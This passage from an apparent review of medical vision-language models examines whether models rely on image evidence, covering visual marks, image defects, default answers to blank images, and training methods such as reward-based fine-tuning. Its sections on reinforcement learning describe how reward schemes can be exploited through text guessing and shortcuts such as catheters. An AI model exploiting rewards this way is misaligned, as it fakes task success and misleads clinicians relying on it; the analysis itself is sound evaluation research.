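Ma and colleagues conclude that misleading cues make models stop using the visual evidence. The red mark may well have this effect, perhaps because marks in published medical images usually surround something abnormal. But the models might also have answered Yes without the mark, since the question suggests a lesion. Ma and colleagues didn't report how the models answered the same question about the same area without a mark.

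Another of their tasks shows several colored boxes on one image and asks which box contains a given lesion. The published example has three boxes, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Ten of the models scored between 33.9% and 40.3%, so the boxes did little to help them find the lesion. The three Hulu-Med models scored 62 to 69%. When the question suggested a wrong color, Hulu-Med-7B's score fell from 65.3% to 33.9%, but that cue was in the text, not the image.

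Marks that only direct attention can also make a model seem better at reading a scan than it is. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) asked four general-purpose models about the relative positions of organs on 4,878 abdominal CT slices, such as whether the left kidney was below the stomach. They randomly rotated and flipped the slices so that the models couldn't answer from knowledge of normal anatomy, and balanced the Yes and No answers. All four models scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing.

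On questions about left and right, GPT-4o's answers matched the image 50.6% of the time but matched normal human anatomy 75.7% of the time. It apparently answered from what it had learned about the body.

Wolf and colleagues then placed letters, numbers or colored dots on the two organs. When the question still named the organs, the marks helped GPT-4o and another model, Pixtral, only slightly. When the question mentioned only the marks ("Is the letter A below the letter B?"), GPT-4o scored over 85% with letters and Pixtral over 75% with dots. The letters appeared on every image, so their presence alone didn't reveal the answer. But GPT-4o did about as well when the letters were on a plain white background, so it didn't need the scan.

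One could separate the two effects of a mark by asking a model the same question about four versions of each image: with neither the finding nor the mark, with only the finding, with only the mark, and with both. If the model answers Yes to, say, 10% of the images with neither and 60% of those with only the mark, it is treating the mark as evidence of disease. If the mark instead makes the model answer Yes more often when the finding is present and No more often when it is absent, the mark is helping the model look in the right place.

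## How much do blur, noise and other image defects change reported accuracy?

The tests so far deliberately swapped images, hid parts of them or drew on them. Images also lose quality by accident. A chest X-ray blurs if the patient breathes during the exposure. Detector electronics add random noise, which is more noticeable at a low radiation dose. An MRI scan takes minutes, and breathing or heartbeats can leave faint repeated copies of the anatomy. Uneven fields inside the scanner make one part of the picture brighter than another. In photographs of the retina, poor focus blurs the blood vessels, and a cataract, which clouds the eye's lens, adds haze.

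Benchmarks contain few images with blur, noise or other defects, partly because their makers remove such images, as the radiologists did for PadChest-GR. A model may therefore be more accurate on a benchmark than in a clinic with old equipment or patients who move during imaging.

### Two hundred images of each kind

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, measured the effect of defects in brain MRIs, chest X-rays and retinal OCT scans, which use light to image a cross-section of the back of the eye. They used 200 images of each type, half normal and half showing disease, and added five defects with software, one at a time: motion, noise, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation. They did not test plain blur.

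Each defect came in two strengths. Weak defects partly obscured the image but left it readable, while strong ones were meant to make it unreadable. The models were GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP. BiomedCLIP classified images as "normal" or "diseased" without writing an answer.

The table gives the averages. The fourth column applies the reported change to the original accuracy, so it is approximate.

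| Scan | Accuracy, original images | Relative change, weak defects | Implied accuracy | Strong defects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.34% | 62.3% | 19.4% |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.06% | 54.7% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.46% | 54.1% | 11.5% |

The changes are relative to the original accuracy, so the chest X-ray result is a loss of about 6 percentage points, not 10. The largest fall that Cheng and colleagues highlight is BiomedCLIP's on chest X-rays with weak noise, from 0.760 to 0.466:

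relative change = (0.466 − 0.760) / 0.760 = −0.387,

or −38.7% (they report 38.5%). In percentage points, the loss is 29.4.

Neither way of stating the loss accounts for chance accuracy, which is 50% here because half of the images show disease. On chest X-rays, the average margin over chance shrank from about 10 percentage points to 4. BiomedCLIP no longer did better than chance, with an accuracy of 0.466 (95% confidence interval 0.425 to 0.510). That interval is narrower than 200 independent guesses would produce, which suggests that BiomedCLIP gave the same answer for most of the noisy films.

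### When a defect raises accuracy

Some weak defects raised accuracy. Cropping brain MRI scans improved the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13.3%, to 0.739. Cheng and colleagues suggest that cropping removed empty background and helped the model focus on the tumour. This is plausible, but the gain is only about 17 more correct answers out of 200. A simple comparison of the two accuracies gives a p-value of about 0.06, well above the reported p < 0.001, although a test that pairs each scan with its cropped version could give a lower value. Each prompt also involved 90 comparisons (six models, five defects and three kinds of scan), so we would expect a few gains by chance.

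Default answers can also raise accuracy. When noise was added to the MRI scans, BiomedCLIP's accuracy rose from 0.770 to 0.801, but its sensitivity fell from 0.950 to 0.782. Because half of the scans were normal, its specificity must have risen from 0.59 to 0.82. BiomedCLIP had called too many healthy brains diseased, and the noise shifted its answers toward "normal". It missed about 17 more tumours and raised about 23 fewer false alarms. A doctor looking for tumours might not consider this an improvement, even though accuracy rose.

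Weak defects on chest X-rays tended to shift answers the other way, toward disease. The Claude models became more sensitive but less accurate. Cheng and colleagues think that some defects make healthy lungs look whiter and that the models mistake this for disease.

The researchers also counted refusals as errors, which makes the results harder to interpret. GPT-4o's accuracy on MRI scans rose by 8.9% with uneven brightness, possibly because it refused fewer questions. The prompt could matter much more than the defect. On chest X-rays with motion defects, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 0.809 when it was asked to reply with a category and 0.331 when it was asked to reason step by step, because the second prompt led to more refusals.

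### Recognizing an unreadable image

The models in this study rarely reported poor image quality, flagging it in 12 to 19% of the images with strong defects. The earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on MRI scans, flagging 94.5% of those with strong noise but none of those with strong rotation. The averages may slightly understate how often the models flag defects that matter, because they include rotated scans, which a doctor can turn the right way up.

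The later Claude version flagged 62.9% of very noisy MRI scans when it could answer freely, but 5.1% when it had to answer with a category. Most benchmarks use prompts that allow only categories such as "normal" or "diseased", which leave little room for a warning.

Models don't always recognize poor image quality, even when asked to rate it. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) had 16 models rate image quality from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the average rating by 20.6%, but brightness changes lowered it by only 0.8%, and some models rated corrupted mammograms up to 31% higher than clean ones. Telling the models that a clean image came from a world-class institution raised its rating by 17%. These ratings don't measure how well the models diagnose disease in poor images.

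### Eye photographs with real defects

Cheng and colleagues also tested retinal photographs that were already poor when they entered the dataset, which came from 147 Chinese hospitals. They compared 100 clear photographs with 100 that had weak defects, and added 100 unreadable ones. Half of the clear photographs and half of those with weak defects showed diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes).

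MedGemma's accuracy was 41% lower and its specificity 77.5% lower on the photographs with weak defects, the largest falls of any model. MedGemma also flagged 78% of the unreadable photographs, the highest rate, so it may have flagged many of the photographs with weak defects too. The scoring would have counted each of these warnings as an error. If so, part of the 41% fall came from the warnings rather than from failure to detect the disease.

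The two groups also show different patients, so any difference in how advanced their disease was would affect the comparison. Synthetic defects are less realistic than real ones, but they make it easier to tell what caused a change because the patient stays the same.

### Larger benchmarks

Other benchmarks use more questions. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) uses 2,681 questions and six image defects on CT, MRI and X-ray images. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested 40 models on 24,894 questions, with 18 defects and seven kinds of image. Three radiologists set two severity levels for each defect. The mild level leaves the signs needed for diagnosis intact, and the severe level makes diagnosis difficult but still possible.

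The table shows the accuracy of seven of the models, in percent. The last column is in percentage points.

| Model | Clean | Mild | Severe | Clean to severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 74.0 | 72.5 | 68.6 | −5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 69.9 | 65.2 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.3 | −6.0 |
| Hulu-Med-14B | 70.0 | 70.2 | 65.4 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 66.5 | 62.0 | −4.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.0 | 58.9 | 52.5 | −8.6 |
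| MedGemma-4B | 58.5 | 58.1 | 53.8 | −4.7 |

All 40 models lost accuracy at the severe level, by 3.1 to 8.6 points. Most of the loss came between the mild and severe levels, but losses of this size are too small to be called a collapse, the term Liu and colleagues use. Three models scored slightly higher with mild defects than with none, by at most 0.7 points. These gains are much smaller than the 13.3% in the smaller study, which is consistent with small samples having exaggerated some of that study's gains.

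Defects specific to one kind of scanner, such as MRI ghosting, lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 5.4 points over the two levels. "Motion" lowered it by 4.6 points, noise by 3.2, "resolution and blur" by 3.0, and changes in brightness or contrast by 2.0. About 91% of the "motion" items are rotated images. Blur from movement is in the "resolution and blur" category, but nearly half of the items in that category have low resolution rather than blur, so the 3.0 points are not the effect of blur alone.

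Liu and colleagues also measured confidence by asking each question ten times and checking how consistent the answers were. The gap between consistency and accuracy grew as image quality fell, which they interpret as overconfidence. However, a model that falls back on a default answer is perfectly consistent even though its answer doesn't depend on the image.

In a check on the synthetic defects, the models ranked in nearly the same order on 2,000 questions about images with real defects. This supports using the benchmark to compare models, but not to estimate how much real defects lower accuracy, since the ranking could be the same even if real defects lowered every model's accuracy twice as much.

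### Blur on its own

In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions and reported blur separately. Motion blur and Gaussian blur caused the largest falls in accuracy, around 8 points each. MedGemma was the most stable model, losing 3.1 points over all the defects. Gemini 2.5 Flash started with the highest accuracy, 67.0%, and fell to about 31%.

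That last result is doubtful because Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 67.4% in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues and lost only 5.4 points at the severe level. Cui and colleagues set the strength of the defects differently, but the other four models they tested lost under 8 points, so harsher defects alone probably don't explain the gap. Refusals or a problem in reading the model's replies could explain it. If the 8-point loss for blur is an average over all five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash might account for most of it.

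Comparing blur with noise also requires making them equally strong, and there is no neutral way to do this. Cui and colleagues adjusted each defect until the image had a set score for structural similarity to the original, which is based on local brightness, contrast and pattern. Two images with the same score can have lost different amounts of medical evidence. For example, blur may erase the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung but leave a large effusion obvious, while noise that gives the same score may leave both visible.

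Image size also matters, because two benchmarks can use the same blur setting and give the model very different images. A 5-pixel blur on a radiograph 2,500 pixels wide becomes less than 2 pixels wide if the model shrinks the image to 896 pixels. On an image that was already 896 pixels wide, the blur would stay at 5 pixels.

Almost all the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the falls may not hold for newer ones.

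### Correct answers to a black image

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, took questions that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently from the clean image. They asked each one again as they added more noise or blur in steps, ending with an all-black image.

The set included 128 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, with equal numbers of Yes and No answers. MedGemma's answers stayed correct through to the black image on 37 questions with noise and 32 with blur. The correct answer was No for 34 of the 37 and 28 of the 32. MedGemma mostly answered No when shown the black image, much as several models did when Lotfinia and colleagues showed them random noise or a picture of a cat.

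This default changed with the order of the answer options. Hao and Floresca asked 120 questions about clean images twice, reversing the options the second time. MedGemma answered No to 65.8% of the questions in the original order and Yes to 77.5% in the reversed order. An accuracy curve may therefore depend partly on the order of the options.

When photographs of skin lesions were replaced with black images, MedGemma chose the first answer option, a precancerous growth called actinic keratosis, in all 346 cases. It was therefore correct on all 64 cases of actinic keratosis, including some it had got wrong at earlier steps, when part of the image was still visible. A graph of its accuracy for this disease would show an improvement at the step where the image was completely removed.

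### Lost evidence, unfamiliar input or a disturbed shortcut

If noise makes a model miss an effusion, the simplest explanation is that the noise hid the fluid. A radiologist would then miss it too, and the model should perhaps have declined to answer. Alternatively, the fluid may still be visible, but the model processes the film badly because it has rarely encountered one so noisy. Or the model may never have relied on the fluid, and the noise hid a thin drainage catheter that it used as a shortcut.

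In the chest X-ray set that Cheng and colleagues used, the normal and pneumonia films came from children aged one to five at a hospital in Guangzhou, while the COVID-19 films came from other public collections. A model could recognize many of the diseased films by their source rather than by signs of disease, as DeGrave and colleagues found with earlier COVID-19 classifiers. Noise could then lower the model's accuracy by hiding the differences between the sources.

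Stable accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a model that gives a default answer regardless of the image will give the same answer when the image is degraded. MedGemma's small losses in accuracy may mean that it copes well with defects or that many of its answers depend little on the image.

Researchers could separate the explanations by degrading one part of the radiograph at a time. They would use radiographs with a radiologist's box around the finding, and others without the finding but with a box in the same place. Each radiograph would appear in four versions: untouched, and with the defect only inside the box, only outside it, or everywhere. They would ask the same question each time and record the margin for Yes. *Med-R2* has CT items with and without an artifact added inside a box, which might supply part of this test.

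| Cause of the fall | Defect inside the box only | Defect outside the box only |
|---|---|---|
| Lost evidence | The margin falls when the finding is present and barely changes when it is absent | Little change |
| Unfamiliar input | The margin shifts whether or not the finding is present | The margin shifts whether or not the finding is present |
| Disturbed shortcut | Little change | The margin falls on films that contain the shortcut |

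Suppose the margin for an effusion is 2.0 on the untouched film, 1.7 with noise only inside the box and 0.5 with noise only outside it. Most of the support for Yes then depends on the area outside the box. That area may include some of the fluid as well as the catheter, so the next step would be to add noise only to a narrow strip over the catheter. As in the masking tests, the researchers would also need a control region the same size as the box.

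The defect should be weak enough to leave the finding readable, unlike the blur in a masking test. Radiologists could check this by reading the same degraded images. If they still find an effusion that the model misses, the model failed to use evidence that was in the image. The radiologists should see the images at the resolution the model receives, because a small effusion can remain visible despite the noise at full size but disappear when the image is shrunk to 224 pixels.

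## Can training make a model depend on the evidence?

Every test so far checked what a finished model's answers depended on. Developers would rather train a model to use the right evidence. Cooke and colleagues partly managed this for an image classifier by retraining it on edited radiographs. For models that write answers, the most common approach is to train a general-purpose model further on medical images and text.

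### Does medical training help?

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) compared the general-purpose models Gemma and LLaVA with their medical counterparts, MedGemma and LLaVA-Med. The LLaVA comparison is looser because it pairs version 1.6 of LLaVA with version 1.5 of LLaVA-Med. Each of the four tasks had 50 images with the disease and 50 without. The researchers asked about each image in six ways, with and without an instruction to answer in one word.

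The table gives the average percentage of correct answers with the one-word instruction. Gemma's refusals are in brackets, and the other models almost never refused.

| Task | Gemma | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour (MRI) | 60 (6) | 79 | 69 | 58 |
| Pneumonia (chest X-ray) | 45 (24) | 70 | 56 | 50 |
| Skin cancer (magnified photographs) | 32 (37) | 58 | 50 | 49 |
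| Breast cancer (tissue under a microscope) | 41 (21) | 51 | 51 | 51 |

McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that medical training brings no consistent advantage. They rely mainly on F1, and a model that always reports disease would score 67 out of 100 on that measure on these balanced sets. For brain tumours, Gemma's F1 was 70, barely above that, and MedGemma's was 83. For breast tissue, Gemma's was 51 and MedGemma's was 38, but only about half of each model's answers were right.

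MedGemma looks better when measured by the share of correct answers. It scored higher than Gemma on all four tasks, and still did on three of them after excluding Gemma's refusals. LLaVA-Med never beat LLaVA, and its F1 for brain tumours was 25, compared with LLaVA's 66.

LLaVA-Med scored exactly 50% on pneumonia with each of the six one-word prompts. Its F1 scores imply that it always chose "No Pneumonia" when the prompt offered two lettered options and always answered "Yes" when asked directly. So the constant answers that Lotfinia and colleagues saw were not specific to their prompt.

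MedGemma's answers also depended heavily on the prompt. It classified 56% of the 100 films correctly when "Pneumonia" was the first option and 75% when it was the second. The published scores imply that it found about 6 of the 50 pneumonias when "Pneumonia" came first and about 25 when it came second, with almost no false alarms in either case. When asked directly whether the image contained pneumonia, it was right 72% of the time with the one-word instruction. Without that instruction, it declined to answer for all 100 films.

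McLaughlin and colleagues also had each model describe the image freely, then had GPT-5.1 diagnose from the description alone. Gemma's average F1 for pneumonia rose from 54 to 65, still below the score for always reporting disease.

None of these comparisons changes the image, so MedGemma's lead could come from signs of the disease or from cues that accompany it. Such cues are especially useful in the pneumonia task because all the films without pneumonia came from CheXpert's "No Finding" group, so almost any sign of illness would separate them from the pneumonia films.

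### Detecting a finding and describing it

Detecting a finding is only the first step in reading a film. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *CheXpercept*, took 14 models through four steps on 2,100 chest radiographs:

1. Say whether a finding is present.
2. Judge whether an outline drawn around it needs correcting.
3. Correct the outline by choosing among marked points and then among candidate outlines.
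4. With the correct outline on the film, describe how far the finding spreads, where it is, how severe it is and which side it mainly affects.

The best medical model at the first step, Hulu-Med-32B, was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the best general-purpose model. The gap appeared at the fourth step. Even after the researchers corrected each model's earlier mistakes, the five medical models got all four attributes right in only 0.8 to 7.8% of cases, while the five general-purpose models with public weights did so in 16.0 to 28.7%.

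Choi and colleagues report in their abstract that medical models have almost no perceptual advantage, but in their discussion they call these models consistently worse. The stronger wording fits the results on the attribute questions, but those questions partly test geometry. Severity, for example, is the area inside the outline divided by the area of the lungs, with cutoffs at one third and two thirds, so a model can measure it without recognizing the disease.

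Requiring all four attributes to be right also widens the gap. The medical model Lingshu-32B was right about the dominant side in 79.0% of cases, close to the 80.7% for the best general-purpose open model, but it got only 41.0% of the locations right. The models are also not matched pairs, and two of the medical ones have 7 billion parameters or fewer. Size can't fully explain the gap, though, because the two 32-billion-parameter medical models also scored clearly lower than a 27-billion-parameter general-purpose model.

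MedGemma-1.5-4B was wrong on every film without the finding, so at the first step it effectively always answered Yes. It scored 66.8% because two thirds of the films had the finding. But the same model did respond to swapped radiographs in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, so a model can evidently use the image under one prompt and give a default answer under another.

### Rewarding correct answers

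In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. In medical question answering, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a correct guess from the question's wording gets the same reward as a correct reading of the scan.

Zafar and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers had trained this way. One learned from about 23,000 medical questions without images, and the other from about 23,000 questions with images from the PMC-VQA collection. The table shows accuracy on 400 questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks. The last row shows CORAL, which Zafar and colleagues trained themselves with a different reward.

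| Model | Real image | Plain gray | Shuffled | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Trained on text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Trained on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

Training on image questions hardly changed the model's advantage from having the real image instead of a gray one, which was 13.0 points before training and 12.5 after. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points with the real image, which is not statistically significant, and by 2.8 points with the gray one. It rose by 20.3 points with no image, so a comparison of only the real-image and no-image scores would make it look as if the model had stopped needing the image.

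Part of the 20-point rise probably comes from the model answering more often when it is given no image. The version trained only on text supports this, because its accuracy rose by 12.5 points without the image and stayed the same with it.

*Beyond Accuracy*, an earlier paper by Zafar and colleagues, reports results for each benchmark, which give better evidence that training taught the model to answer from the text. On PMC-VQA, the source of the training questions, image training raised accuracy from 50% to 57% with the real image and from 29% to 48% with a gray image. The model had apparently learned which answers tend to be correct in that collection. On the other three benchmarks, accuracy with a gray image stayed the same or fell, which is why the average rose so little.

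### When two measures of image use disagree

*Beyond Accuracy* measures image use by how much accuracy falls when the researchers shuffle the images, and by the share of answers that change, whether or not they were correct. Across all four benchmarks, image training reduced the share of changed answers from 48.2% to 39.8%.

On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, image training increased the loss of accuracy from 9 to 17 points but reduced the share of changed answers from 43% to 29%. Zafar and colleagues treat the second figure as the better guide and conclude that the model used the image less. But the model may have used the image more. The original model changed 43 answers out of 100 for a net loss of 9 correct ones, while the trained model changed 29 for a net loss of 17, so many of the original model's changes may have been noise.

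The text-trained version did better on PathVQA, a set of microscope images, with shuffled images (65%) than with the correct ones (56%). This is weak evidence that the correct images hurt its performance, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 points in favor of the shuffled images to 5 points against.

"Shuffled" also has different meanings in the two papers. In the CORAL paper, Zafar and colleagues describe cutting each image into small squares and rearranging them, but in *Beyond Accuracy* they describe substituting another image from the same benchmark. The figures for the three models that both papers cover are practically identical, so they evidently come from the same runs, and one description is probably wrong. The difference matters because a model that keeps its answer after the squares move may still be using the texture inside them, whereas a model that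 keeps its answer when given a different patient's image may be ignoring the image, or the two images may support the same answer.

The same uncertainty applies to what the models write about the images. In 38% of its responses, the original model described something visual in its reasoning but gave the same answer for the shuffled image. Image training raised this to 43%.

### Rewarding an answer that changes

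With CORAL, Zafar and colleagues tried to make ignoring the image costly. For each training question, they searched for the most similar image with a different recorded answer. They measured similarity with CLIP and collected 5,778 pairs. The model answers the same question about both images and receives

r = 1[a(x) = y] + λ · 1[a(x) ≠ a(x⁻)],

where x is the original image, x⁻ the similar one, a(·) the model's answer and y the correct answer for x. Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. With λ set to 0.5, the possible rewards are:

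| Answer for the original image | Answer for the similar image | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Different | 1.5 |
| Correct | The same | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Different | 0.5 |
| Wrong | The same | 0 |

If the first film shows an effusion and the second does not, a model that always answers Yes scores 1.0, and one that answers Yes and then No scores 1.5. But a model that answers No and then Yes, which is wrong for both films, scores 0.5. That is more than a model scores for answering No both times, which is right for the second film.

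The reward also doesn't depend on why the answer changed. If the first patient has a drainage catheter and the second doesn't, a model that looks only for the catheter earns the full 1.5. The similar image's different answer may also be to a different question, a weakness shared by the researchers' test with similar images. If the second image also shows an effusion, a model that correctly answers Yes for both loses the bonus.

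Some of these problems could be fixed by labeling both images for the same finding and giving the bonus for a correct answer on the second image, rather than for any answer that differs from the first. Adding pairs with the same label would discourage the model from changing its answer without reason. To stop the model from relying on catheters, the training set would also need pairs in which both patients have a catheter but only one has an effusion.

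### What CORAL gained

CORAL's accuracy was 6.7 points higher than the original model's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 12.5. The share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. Zafar and colleagues call this share the visual hallucination rate and take its fall as a sign of better grounding.

The rest of the results make that doubtful. CORAL's accuracy with a gray image rose by 7.5 points, slightly more than its accuracy with the real image did, so better guessing could account for the whole gain. When the researchers shuffled the image, CORAL gave the same answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original model. A reward for changing answers would be expected to lower that rate, and Zafar and colleagues call the result unfavorable.

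More stable answers alone can also lower the hallucination rate, because fewer answers change in either direction. The share of questions that the model got right with the real image but wrong with the shuffled one fell too, from 26.8% to 22.5%, as calculated from the published figures. The net benefit of the real image over the shuffled one rose from 12.8 to 16.5 points, but the increase was not statistically significant.

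The test also used only 100 questions per benchmark, and three of the four benchmarks were sources of CORAL's training pairs. The largest gain in accuracy, 15 points, was on PMC-VQA, where the hallucination rate didn't improve. The best evidence that CORAL learned something that carries over to new questions is the 14-point fall in hallucination rate on VQA-RAD, the only benchmark outside the training pool. The interval for that fall excludes zero, but the interval for the 6-point gain in accuracy on VQA-RAD runs from −6 to 18.

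The published comparison of the four models omits two tests that would help clarify the reward's effect. The first is to train a model on the same pairs with λ set to 0, which would separate the effect of the bonus from that of extra practice. The second is to measure how often CORAL changes its answer for new pairs of similar images, which is the behavior the bonus is meant to produce.

### Training for consistent answers

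A model that answers Yes to "Is there a pleural effusion?" should also answer Yes to "Does this film show a pleural effusion?" Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether fine-tuning MedGemma-4B to answer such paraphrases consistently also made its attention heatmaps match the causal map made by hiding one patch at a time.

The correlation between the two maps stayed slightly negative after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only layers 15 to 19 brought it closer to zero, at −0.050. Fine-tuning all the layers moved it further from zero, even though that version changed its answers least often when the wording changed. With about 12,000 training examples instead of 500, the correlations for both versions were still negative, at −0.115 and −0.145. All these correlations are weak, so the differences between them matter less than the lack of any clear improvement.

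Fine-tuning made the heatmaps look better. On CheXlocalize, the hottest point of the attention map fell inside the radiologist's outline in 7.2% of cases before fine-tuning and in 42.9% after fine-tuning all the layers. A doctor checking the heatmaps by eye would probably trust the fine-tuned model more.

Consistency training can reward a model for ignoring the scan. Two paraphrases of a question about the same scan should get the same answer. A model that answers from the name of the finding will give the same answer to both, but one that uses the scan and misreads a faint finding may not. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the version fine-tuned in all layers gave the same answer with and without the image up to 77.9% of the time. They describe this as trading image use for consistency.

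### Training on written causal chains

Another approach is to teach the model to reason in the order a radiologist might. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, introduce MedCausalX, which first locates the anatomy (A), then describes the abnormality (P), and finally gives the diagnosis (Y). For an image I and a question q, they write the model's probability of producing all three as

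p(Y, P, A | I, q) = p(A | I, q) · p(P | A, I, q) · p(Y | A, P, I, q).

This equation is the chain rule of probability and holds for any model that writes the three parts in that order, so it doesn't force the diagnosis to depend on the location. The last term is still conditioned on the image and the question, so the model can draw a box around an effusion and then diagnose it from the catheter or the question's wording.

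The training data could make the model depend on the evidence. In the supplement to *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, Lin and colleagues describe 89,342 images with correct and deliberately flawed chains of reasoning. They made the flawed chains by moving or resizing the anatomical boxes, or by attaching the wrong abnormality to a region. The model learns to write a first analysis, marked by a special token, and then to check and correct it after a second token.

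Lin and colleagues call these changes proxy interventions and caution that they only approximate real ones. The changes mostly affect the annotations, not the pixels. The moved boxes also had to keep an intersection over union above 70% with the originals. A square box 300 pixels wide moved 50 pixels sideways just meets this limit and still covers five sixths of the original area. The model may therefore learn to correct badly placed boxes without learning how the diagnosis changes when the disease disappears.

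After this stage, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, the right format and consistent reasoning. GPT-4o checks consistency by judging whether each step follows from the one before. A chain of reasoning can pass this check and still describe something that isn't in the image, since a diagnosis of effusion follows logically from a reported effusion even if the image shows none. The consistency reward seemed to improve accuracy, which averaged 73.0% with a reward for accuracy alone and 81.2% when accuracy and consistency had equal weight.

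MedCausalX scored 81.2% on the four benchmarks, and MedVLM-R1, the best of the other models, scored 79.1%. MedCausalX's rate of mentioning things absent from both the image and the reference answer was 36.4%, compared with 47.1%. Its boxes also overlapped more with the reference boxes, and radiologists rated its localization and descriptions better than those of two competing models.

Lin and colleagues don't report a test that removes, swaps or partly hides the image to see whether the diagnosis changes. Their evidence for causal reasoning consists of accuracy, overlap with reference boxes, hallucination rates and radiologists' ratings. A masking test would be easy to run on MedCausalX, because the model outputs the region its diagnosis is supposed to rely on. The model would have to diagnose each masked image without its earlier chain of reasoning in the prompt, since it could otherwise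 copy the answer from that text.
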